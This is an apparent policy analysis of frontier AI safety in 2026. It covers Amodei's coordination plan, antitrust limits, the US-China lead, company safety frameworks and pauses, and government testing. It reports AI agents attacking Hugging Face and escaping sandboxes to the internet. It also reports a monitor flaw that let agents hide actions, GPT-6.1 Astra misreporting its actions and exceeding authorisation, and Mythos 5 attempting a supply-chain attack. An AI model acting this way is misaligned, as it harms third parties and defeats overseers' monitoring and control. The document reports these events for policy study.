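Amodei believed that AI had started advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and that the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The shorter period ends in March 2027, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

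His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company admits them, as Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to do.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

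The steps do not have to happen in this order. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to study how models go wrong.

That is much longer than any single delay Amodei has proposed. Even if companies waited 90 days before using each new model to help build its successor, they would need about four to eight generations of models to gain that much time. The dangerous capabilities might arrive before then, so these waits could provide the time he wants only if they began early or if other limits also slowed progress.

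Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposal on the day it appeared. Trump was less receptive and called the idea that AI would take over the world or destroy humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

### How antitrust law limits cooperation

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research, but the law firm says it would only partly protect a joint slowdown.

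Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, also called xAI). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their evidence includes the public replies to Amodei's essay and the employees' letter from July.

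The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", a line from their complaint quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not object if each company decides by itself to slow down. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies control safety through private agreements.

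The Supreme Court accepted a similar principle in 1978. A society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price and argued that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. That precedent is a serious problem for any agreement whose only justification is that competing is dangerous. But the engineers' ban was in writing, while the plaintiffs in the AI case still have to show that the companies made an agreement. The fact that several executives praised the same essay does not necessarily mean they made one.

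The case was still at an early stage in November. A judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but that ruling does not settle whether anyone broke the law. The lawsuit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because companies that lose an antitrust case may have to pay three times the damage they caused.

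Suspicion of a joint slowdown is reasonable. If four companies each spend $10 billion a year developing new models and all agree to pause that work for six months, each can save up to $5 billion while its customers keep paying. The companies might sincerely want to be safe and still benefit as a cartel would.

CBS News quoted Amodei asking the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies could start work on safety without waiting for an exemption. But by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had also tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual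 defence bill.

Antitrust officials from both parties doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect leading companies from competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which collects these remarks, also reports that the antitrust division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any leading AI company with a concern.

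The officials' answer is convincing for technical information. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies announced that sharing details of computer threats was unlikely to cause problems, because it doesn't require competitors to discuss prices, output or plans. Companies could probably share a newly discovered jailbreak on the same basis. But Mondaq notes that the 2014 policy doesn't necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases, which Amodei's second step requires.

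The disagreement is partly about how much legal certainty companies should have before they cooperate. Lawfare argues that real and perceived legal uncertainty discourages companies from working together on safety, and that a coordinated pause is the hardest case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law can separate genuine safety cooperation from illegal agreements. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but also suggest how companies could hold safety talks until the government provides leadership.

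The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance. It could also review a specific proposal in advance and say whether it intended to sue. Neither step would stop private lawsuits, so a company that wanted full protection for a joint slowdown would need a statute.

The simplest solution is for Congress to impose the slowdown. A company that waits 60 days because the law requires it has not made an agreement with its competitors. Companies are also generally free to lobby together for such a law, even if it would reduce competition. If Congress prefers an antitrust exemption, it should bar the companies from discussing prices or customers and let an outside body decide when the slowdown ends, because the companies would have an incentive to prolong it.

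### How far ahead is the United States?

American rules cannot bind Chinese developers, so the size of the American lead matters a great deal. Some people use "the lead" to mean the lead in chips, while others mean the lead in the best private models or in the best models that anyone can download.

Anthropic says that democracies have a "substantial lead in compute", meaning the computing power needed to train and run models. Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from stricter controls on them. How many months a lead in computing power is worth also depends on how fast AI is progressing. Suppose American companies have three times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, and that better chips and algorithms together increase the effective computing power behind the best models ninefold each year. The lead is then worth six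 months, because two threefold increases make a ninefold one. If progress became twice as fast, the same lead would be worth three months.

Even that calculation assumes that Chinese companies use their chips as effectively as American companies do and do not copy American results. One way to copy is distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. Willison reports that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". If copying is common, a company that delays the release of a model also delays the competitors who would learn from it, so waiting puts it at less of a disadvantage than it seems.

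Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. This figure does not measure the gap between the United States and China, because some open-weight models come from other countries and Chinese companies may have better models they have not released.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* disputes the usual reason for caring about the lead, which is that the United States and China are in a zero-sum contest won by whoever first builds human-level AI. If being first brings no decisive advantage, falling a few months behind is an ordinary commercial problem, but if the first country to build such a system could use it to dominate the others, even a short delay might be unacceptable. Neither side can prove its case from past technologies, because they disagree about what a system that doesn't exist yet could do.

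### Which waits the United States could afford

A wait before release affects a company's lead differently from a wait before internal use. If a company has to hold each finished model for 30 days before selling it, its engineers can use that time to work on the next one. Every release is a month late, but the delay does not grow. A two-month lead would shrink to one month and stay there. To stay ahead through a 90-day review, a company would need a lead of more than three months, so the review could erase its whole advantage over open-weight models if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

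A wait before a company may use a model to develop its successor is more expensive, because it adds to the length of every generation. Suppose each generation takes six months without a wait, and a Chinese rival keeps making six months of progress every six months. With a 90-day wait, the American company makes six months of progress every nine months. It loses a third of a month of its lead each month, so a six-month lead lasts for 18 months. The table gives the time before the rival catches up:

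| Lead at the start | With a 30-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21 months | 9 months |
| 6 months | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 12 months | 7 years | 3 years |

These figures are pessimistic in that engineers could do some useful work during the wait, but they are too optimistic if AI speeds up development. If AI shortened each generation to two months, a company with a 90-day wait would make two months of progress every five months, and its six-month lead would last only ten months. The wait would shrink the lead fastest when self-improvement is fastest, which is also when people would most want more time to examine each model.

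A lead of even three months therefore looks long enough for a 30-day wait. A 90-day wait before internal use would be safe for several years only with a lead of about a year or an agreement that also slowed the rival. Legislators could reduce the risk by reviewing the lead regularly and shortening the wait if the lead fell below a stated level. However, that rule would encourage companies to exaggerate how close China was.

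### Chip controls

Supporters of export controls hope that slowing China down will make it easier to wait. Lau and colleagues report that in early December 2026, lawmakers in Congress wanted to add parts of four chip bills to the annual defence bill: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the BLADE Act. The latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, as well as remote access to them. Both the Republican Speaker of the House and the Democrat expected to replace him favoured adding chip restrictions.

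The Trump administration had been moving in the other direction. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the technology company Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. The approved chips could still reduce the American lead if deliveries resumed.

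Controls on the chips themselves are also easy to avoid if a Chinese company can rent the same chips in another country. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to deal with such rentals. A week later, it restricted exports to seven companies in Southeast Asia, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

The race models support only part of the argument for controls. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead lets the leader be safer, but greater enmity makes it less safe. If controls increased the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also increased enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.33. *Safety Not Guaranteed* adds the danger that a frustrated rival might gamble. Controls are most likely to help if they slow China a great deal and American companies spend the extra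 time on safety. Without a rule requiring this, the companies could use the larger lead to earn more money instead.

### Talks with China

Amodei's second and third steps are in tension, because he wants to cooperate with authoritarian governments but also to keep them behind. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* found the same approach in an essay he published in June, in which cooperation mainly meant an alliance of democracies protected by export controls. Tom's Hardware quoted the state newspaper China Daily, which called the September plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

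Amodei's approach could still work as a bargaining strategy. A country that is losing a race has more reason to accept a limit on it, and the leading country could offer to relax its controls in return. But China would have to believe that the United States would do so.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that a coalition of democracies is not enough for risks as large as those Amodei describes. It calls for the United Nations General Assembly to begin work on verifying limits on AI, using experience from arms control. It also proposes that a body with broader membership have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. Such a body would have more legitimacy than an American agency, but its members would have to trust it with their most valuable secrets, and it could take years to create.

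The United States and China have started a dialogue on AI, and Trump has spoken of "joint guardrails" without specifying what they would be. They could be as modest as a telephone line for reporting accidents or as ambitious as a shared limit on AI self-improvement. The telephone line would be easy to agree on because neither country would have to slow down or open its laboratories to inspectors. It might prevent one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it would do little to reduce the pressure to race.

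A shared limit would require each country to check what the other was doing in its data centres. The country that was behind would also need a reason to accept the limit. In the example with a minimum standard, the rival benefited from a common rule at enmity 0.5 but not at enmity 1. If China's leaders regard an American victory as no better than a disaster, they would need some other reason to agree.

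Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose a trade in which the country that is behind promises not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they are not building weapons. In their model, such a pact can hold without outside enforcement because each side would lose by leaving it. But when the rewards of being first are high, it works only for some sizes of the gap between the rivals. American medical or energy research might suit such a trade, and so might access to chips under inspection. A permanent ban on selling advanced chips to China would remove one of the most valuable things the United States could offer.

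## Have companies kept their own safeguards under competition?

Theories of racing predict that companies with close rivals will give up some safety. Evidence of this should appear in the safety promises companies publish and in what they do when those promises become hard to keep. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made their promises depend more on what their rivals do. In 2026 both companies also stopped important work for safety reasons, sometimes for weeks. Outsiders have much less evidence about xAI and Meta.

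### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, Anthropic accepted that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. However, since October 2024, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

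Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026:

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic promises to hold back | When it lacks safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | When it has a significant lead, or when its rivals have all contained the risk and it has not matched them |
| How much rivals matter | Only in an exceptional case | They determine whether the promise applies |
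| Stronger safeguards for future models | A condition for training and release | Partly public goals that are "not hard commitments", partly recommendations for the whole industry |

Anthropic changed the policy because it feared pausing alone while less careful rivals continued. It admitted that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a statement to Business Insider, it also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Anthropic therefore changed the policy under competitive pressure, before a pause had made it lose its lead.

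The new promise covers only models over Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Anthropic will delay such a model if the company is clearly ahead, or if every competitor with a similar model can show that it has contained the risk and Anthropic cannot yet do as well. Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, although that is when a race is most dangerous.

Even if Anthropic had a real lead, its promise might not apply, because it would need clear evidence that no rival would soon build such a model. If each of five rivals independently had a 10% chance of doing so, the probability that none would is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which few people would call clear evidence.

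Readers disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, stresses that the company did not lower any of its existing protections. Anthropic did give up the duty to reach some future ones, such as a demanding standard for protecting a model's weights from well-funded hackers, which became a recommendation to the industry. A critic in the LessWrong debate on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the move from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive", since Anthropic could have written the condition into the policy from the start. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some outsiders concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

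GovAI is right about the models of early 2026, whose users would have noticed no difference, but the critics have a valid objection when it comes to later models. The old pledge was meant to apply once existing protections were no longer enough. In April Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, without specifying when it would do so.

Anthropic had loosened its rules before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it had a model that needed the third, ASL-3. When it released such a model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not published the detailed warning signs it had promised for ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it did define the abilities that would call for ASL-4. Eight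 days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protecting the model's weights from sophisticated insiders.

Some revisions to companies' safeguards have a better explanation than competition. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It also reported its own lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late and tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In April 2026 it made its safety policy stricter by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports.

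The timing of the weaker rules is harder to excuse. Anthropic narrowed the security standard just before having to meet it. It dropped the pledge to pause two weeks after writing that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for AI research. A company does learn most about a rule's faults when the rule is about to apply, but weakening it then also saves the most money.

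### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI made room for competition in its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions for doing so:

1. It must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
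4. It must still keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

The last condition presumably requires OpenAI's safeguards to be more protective than the rival's, which is a weak requirement. If OpenAI's filters stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a rival released a model whose filters stopped 50%, OpenAI could cut its own figure to 60% and still meet the condition. The third condition should prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met it. It could argue that criminals will use the rival's model anyway, so weakening its own filters would add little risk. If several companies reasoned this way, each could lower its safeguards a little after the others did. OpenAI would at least have to acknowledge an adjustment, which gives outsiders a chance to object.

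Fortune (2025) reported that critics attacked the clause as soon as it appeared. They also objected that OpenAI no longer required tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into other policies, such as limits on using its products in political campaigns.

In late July 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had assessed the most serious risks from its models. The Financial Times broke the story, which the Russian-language article *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026) summarises. OpenAI gave the work on biological and cyber risks to other teams and kept its Preparedness Framework. The change might help if safety staff now work more closely with the engineers who build the models. But OpenAI no longer has a single team responsible for the most serious risks, and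 the change came in the same month that its agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Shorter tests in 2024 and 2025

Companies can also keep a safety testing rule but spend less time on the tests. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its model GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days with new OpenAI models, while earlier testers had months. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, responded that automation had helped the company find "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

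His answer is reasonable for tests that a computer can run alone. If automation makes these ten times faster, a week of testing covers as much as 70 days did before. His answer is less reassuring for work that depends on people getting to know a model, such as finding an unusual way past its safeguards. The press reports relied largely on unnamed sources and concern models that are now old. Companies could settle the question for newer models by publishing when internal and outside testers received each one.

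### The pauses and delays

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back work more often than their written promises required. The table adds one earlier case, from 2025:

| When | Company | What it held back | How long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Release of an open-weight model | Until August 2025 | Wish for more tests |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face attack |
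| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The attack and test results |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents with its own models |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model's escape to the internet |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Release cancelled | Test results |
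| November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Wish for better security and alignment |

Pretraining is the first phase of training, and reinforcement learning is the later phase that relies on rewards.

#### After an incident

Once OpenAI discovered what its agents had done in July, it quickly stopped its frontier models from running code, or using tools that could reach the internet, in its research clusters. It then checked each project before letting it resume. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in training, citing the attack and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI used the time to isolate its training environments and extend monitoring to previously unmonitored work. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued,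 as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported.

Under one of OpenAI's new rules, the monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August after the repairs, but 23 days later a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and set teams of agents to look for ways out. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI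 fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

The public learned of the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks later. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's systems from earlier in the year, which found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The September pause led to repairs, and OpenAI alone decided when they were good enough.

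Anthropic disclosed its pause in a less orderly way. On 14 August the company said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) traces the decision to two incidents that Anthropic had reported in late July, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Both statements can be true because the pause covered only part of its training, but a competitor who read the first would have thought that Anthropic was still training at full speed.

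Pauses like these are weak evidence that companies put safety ahead of competition. A developer whose agents have just broken into another company has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and its own customers, and it may need to stop to find out what happened. Restraint is stronger evidence when nothing has gone wrong yet.

#### Before an incident

In an early example from July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model indefinitely to run more safety tests, because it could not recall the weights after release. Liberal.gr's *Νέα αναβολή για το μοντέλο GPT-5 με εντολή Άλτμαν* reports that on the same day the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open-weight model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests. OpenAI released its own model in August, so it accepted a delay of a few weeks while a rival was attracting the same developers.

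OpenAI also held back parts of Astra's development and release in August 2026. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI had reported the model's possible hacking abilities after internal tests. This was close to how a safety framework should work, because a test result led to stronger safeguards before customers had the model. However, OpenAI was already rebuilding its security after the attack, and it might have strengthened Astra's safeguards more slowly if the attack had not happened.

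The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October but shelved over safety concerns. Internal tests found that it misreported its own actions more often than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks, but it sometimes did so by using outside tools without permission (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). By shelving it, OpenAI gave up an improvement that customers would have noticed.

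OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* notes that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Many businesses would also not want an agent that ignores its instructions and then misdescribes what it did. The decision shows that a company can shelve its own product because of its own tests, but not that OpenAI would shelve a model that pleased its customers but could help someone make a biological weapon.

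Anthropic's delay of pretraining is the longest on the list. Amodei said it was not a response to any incident or to a credible concern that one had occurred. He promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the work on security and alignment by January. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, Anthropic also postponed general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another while it finished testing.

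This is better evidence of restraint than the summer pauses, with some qualifications. The 14-day wait before a new model is allowed to help develop its successors is still an experiment. Anthropic continued with smaller research projects and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it had new products to sell during the delay. Better protection for its weights also keeps its trade secrets from competitors, so part of the work is a good investment even for a company that cares only about profit. No new incident prompted the delay, but the summer's incidents had made safety a much more urgent issue for every AI company.

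Anthropic chose this delay nine months after it dropped its pledge to pause, so weakening the pledge did not immediately make the company less cautious. But a company that holds back by choice can stop holding back without breaking a promise.

### What the scorecards measure

Two projects have tried to compare companies systematically. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) turned the commitments that President Biden obtained in 2023 into a detailed scoring guide and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about its actions. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13%. The six highest scorers, all with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

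OpenAI's score of 83% is based on published evidence, so it may differ from the share of promises the company kept. If one company takes nine of ten promised steps but publishes evidence of only five, it scores 50%, while a company that takes six and publishes evidence of them all scores 60%. Security is especially hard to score this way, because a company that protects its model weights well has good reason not to explain how. When a promise is vague, the scorer also has to decide what would satisfy it.

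Wang and colleagues think the main flaw was in the commitments' design, because nobody created a mechanism to monitor them or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out. More than two years later, outsiders still could not tell what many companies had done. The White House Accord of 2026 only partly fixes this, because its outside auditors do not have to publish their findings.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more subjects and relies more on judgement. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while the other five, including xAI and Meta, received a D or lower. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which includes plans for controlling much more capable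 systems. The grades depend on how much safety the experts think is enough, and the institute, which chose the indicators, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The grades are more useful for comparing companies than for judging whether any of them is safe.

Neither project can show whether competition is weakening safeguards. That would require scoring the same companies every year by the same method, ideally with access to internal records. Both sets of results also predate Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge and all the pauses of 2026. They do show that companies that signed the same promises have behaved very differently, at least in public, which is a problem for any system that depends on every leading developer being careful.

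### What the delays cost

OpenAI says that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its two pauses in reinforcement learning lasted a total of 25 days, about 7% of a year, though some work continued and some stayed on hold for longer. Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. That gave customers an obvious alternative, but there is no good evidence yet of how many switched.

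Anthropic's six-week delay could matter more. According to Mathur, Amodei calls it substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and he puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay gives up almost half the lead over a rival three months behind, and about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over a Chinese developer. The effect on sales will not appear until 2027 at the earliest, because customers would not have received the new model for some time anyway.

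These costs were probably smaller than they look, because OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the summer after each had trouble with its own agents. A legal waiting period would slow developers down deliberately. A wait of a few weeks would probably not ruin a leading developer, since OpenAI had Astra ready by September and Anthropic had new models on sale in November.

### A race to the top or a need for law

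Amodei thinks Anthropic's record shows that a race to the top works, with one company's good practices spreading to the others. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". OpenAI's matching promise on embedded evaluators fits his account better than the two companies' pauses do. Each company paused because of its own incidents or tests, and Anthropic disclosed its summer pause only after OpenAI had announced one, so there is little sign that either copied the other.

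Companies can also follow each other in weakening their commitments. Anthropic made its exception for reckless rivals in 2024, OpenAI adopted a similar clause in 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic turned the exception into the general rule. Other developers may not have influenced either decision, but thezvi asks why anyone else should make a firm commitment if Anthropic cannot. Because Anthropic is known for caution, its retreat can lower expectations more than a similar change by a company from which people expected little.

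The evidence supports a limited version of the race to the top. Leading companies will sometimes delay valuable work for weeks, and they can improve their security a great deal in that time. They have not shown that they would stop for many months while a careless competitor moved ahead. Anthropic, the company with the most to gain from a reputation for restraint, has said in writing that it cannot promise to do so, which is the strongest reason for a law.

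A law that only makes companies follow their published frameworks would not be enough, because a company can rewrite its framework before a rule in it becomes inconvenient. Legislators would have to set some of the conditions for stopping, or give that job to a body that does not compete with the developers.

Anthropic will face a useful test in January 2027. If its security work is unfinished by then and a rival has just released a stronger model, it will have to choose between extending the delay and keeping up with the rival, and its policy would probably allow either.

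## Can governments judge models competently and fairly?

A law that takes the final decision about releasing a model away from AI companies will usually give it to officials, who can also get it wrong. They may not know enough to tell a dangerous model from a safe one, or may use their power to punish companies they dislike. The British and American governments have tested dozens of frontier models, so there is some evidence about their competence. Most of the evidence about fairness comes from June 2026, when the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

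### Testing in Britain, the United States and the EU

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says*. Its American counterpart, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, its parent agency. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because testers can evaluate the same model more than once. CAISI became CAISSI after President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but its work is much the same.

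Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with few or no safeguards, so it can measure what the models can do. CAISI can also test models in classified settings with experts from other agencies. Where the testing time is publicly known, it is short. Anthropic gave both governments access to Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch, and the June executive order allows up to 30 days.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately. The lists also do not show whether any of AISI's findings delayed a release or changed its terms. AISI cannot force a company to fix anything, so its influence depends on the company's cooperation.

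The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also had a serious accident. During a routine test of hacking abilities in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission, according to *Updates on AISI's work*. AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). It published an incident report and tightened its security. Government testers therefore need the same isolation and monitoring as the companies, especially when testing models without safeguards.

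The European Commission's AI Office has much stronger legal powers than either institute, including the power to demand changes to a model. However, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models only since August 2026, and four months is too short to judge how well it uses its powers. The office had about 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on other tasks, such as funding research and helping businesses adopt AI.

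### What CAISI can afford

CAISI's budget for the 2026 financial year was about $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the government to give CAISI more money, estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads. At that price, the whole budget would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing power. The institute thinks CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, or $26 million for a minimal version.

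Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Institute for Progress calculates that CAISI would have $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as the UK does. That comparison exaggerates the shortfall, since a larger country doesn't need more people to test the same model. But the leading American companies release models faster than a team of CAISI's size can study them closely, and CAISI also has to assess Chinese models and help write technical standards.

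Both the White House and Congress want to spend more on CAISI. The administration asked for $27 million for 2027, before it had seen what Mythos could do. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In June, though, a House budget rule prevented members from authorising more than $20 million in a bill that would also give CAISI a permanent basis in law.

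CAISI's biggest problem is that nobody has to listen to it, and more money would not solve that. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. CAISI tested Fable 5 in the days before the model went offline, but its results seem to have had little influence on the decision to take it offline. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Expert staff can't improve decisions if political officials ignore them, so a law that gives the government power to block models should require it to obtain its testers' written findings and respond to them.

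### What secret benchmarks cost

The June order gave the main role in judging models to the NSA instead of CAISI. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explains that the public has no chance to comment on the NSA's criteria, and that a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets them. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), notes that officials could expand or narrow the review without telling the public.

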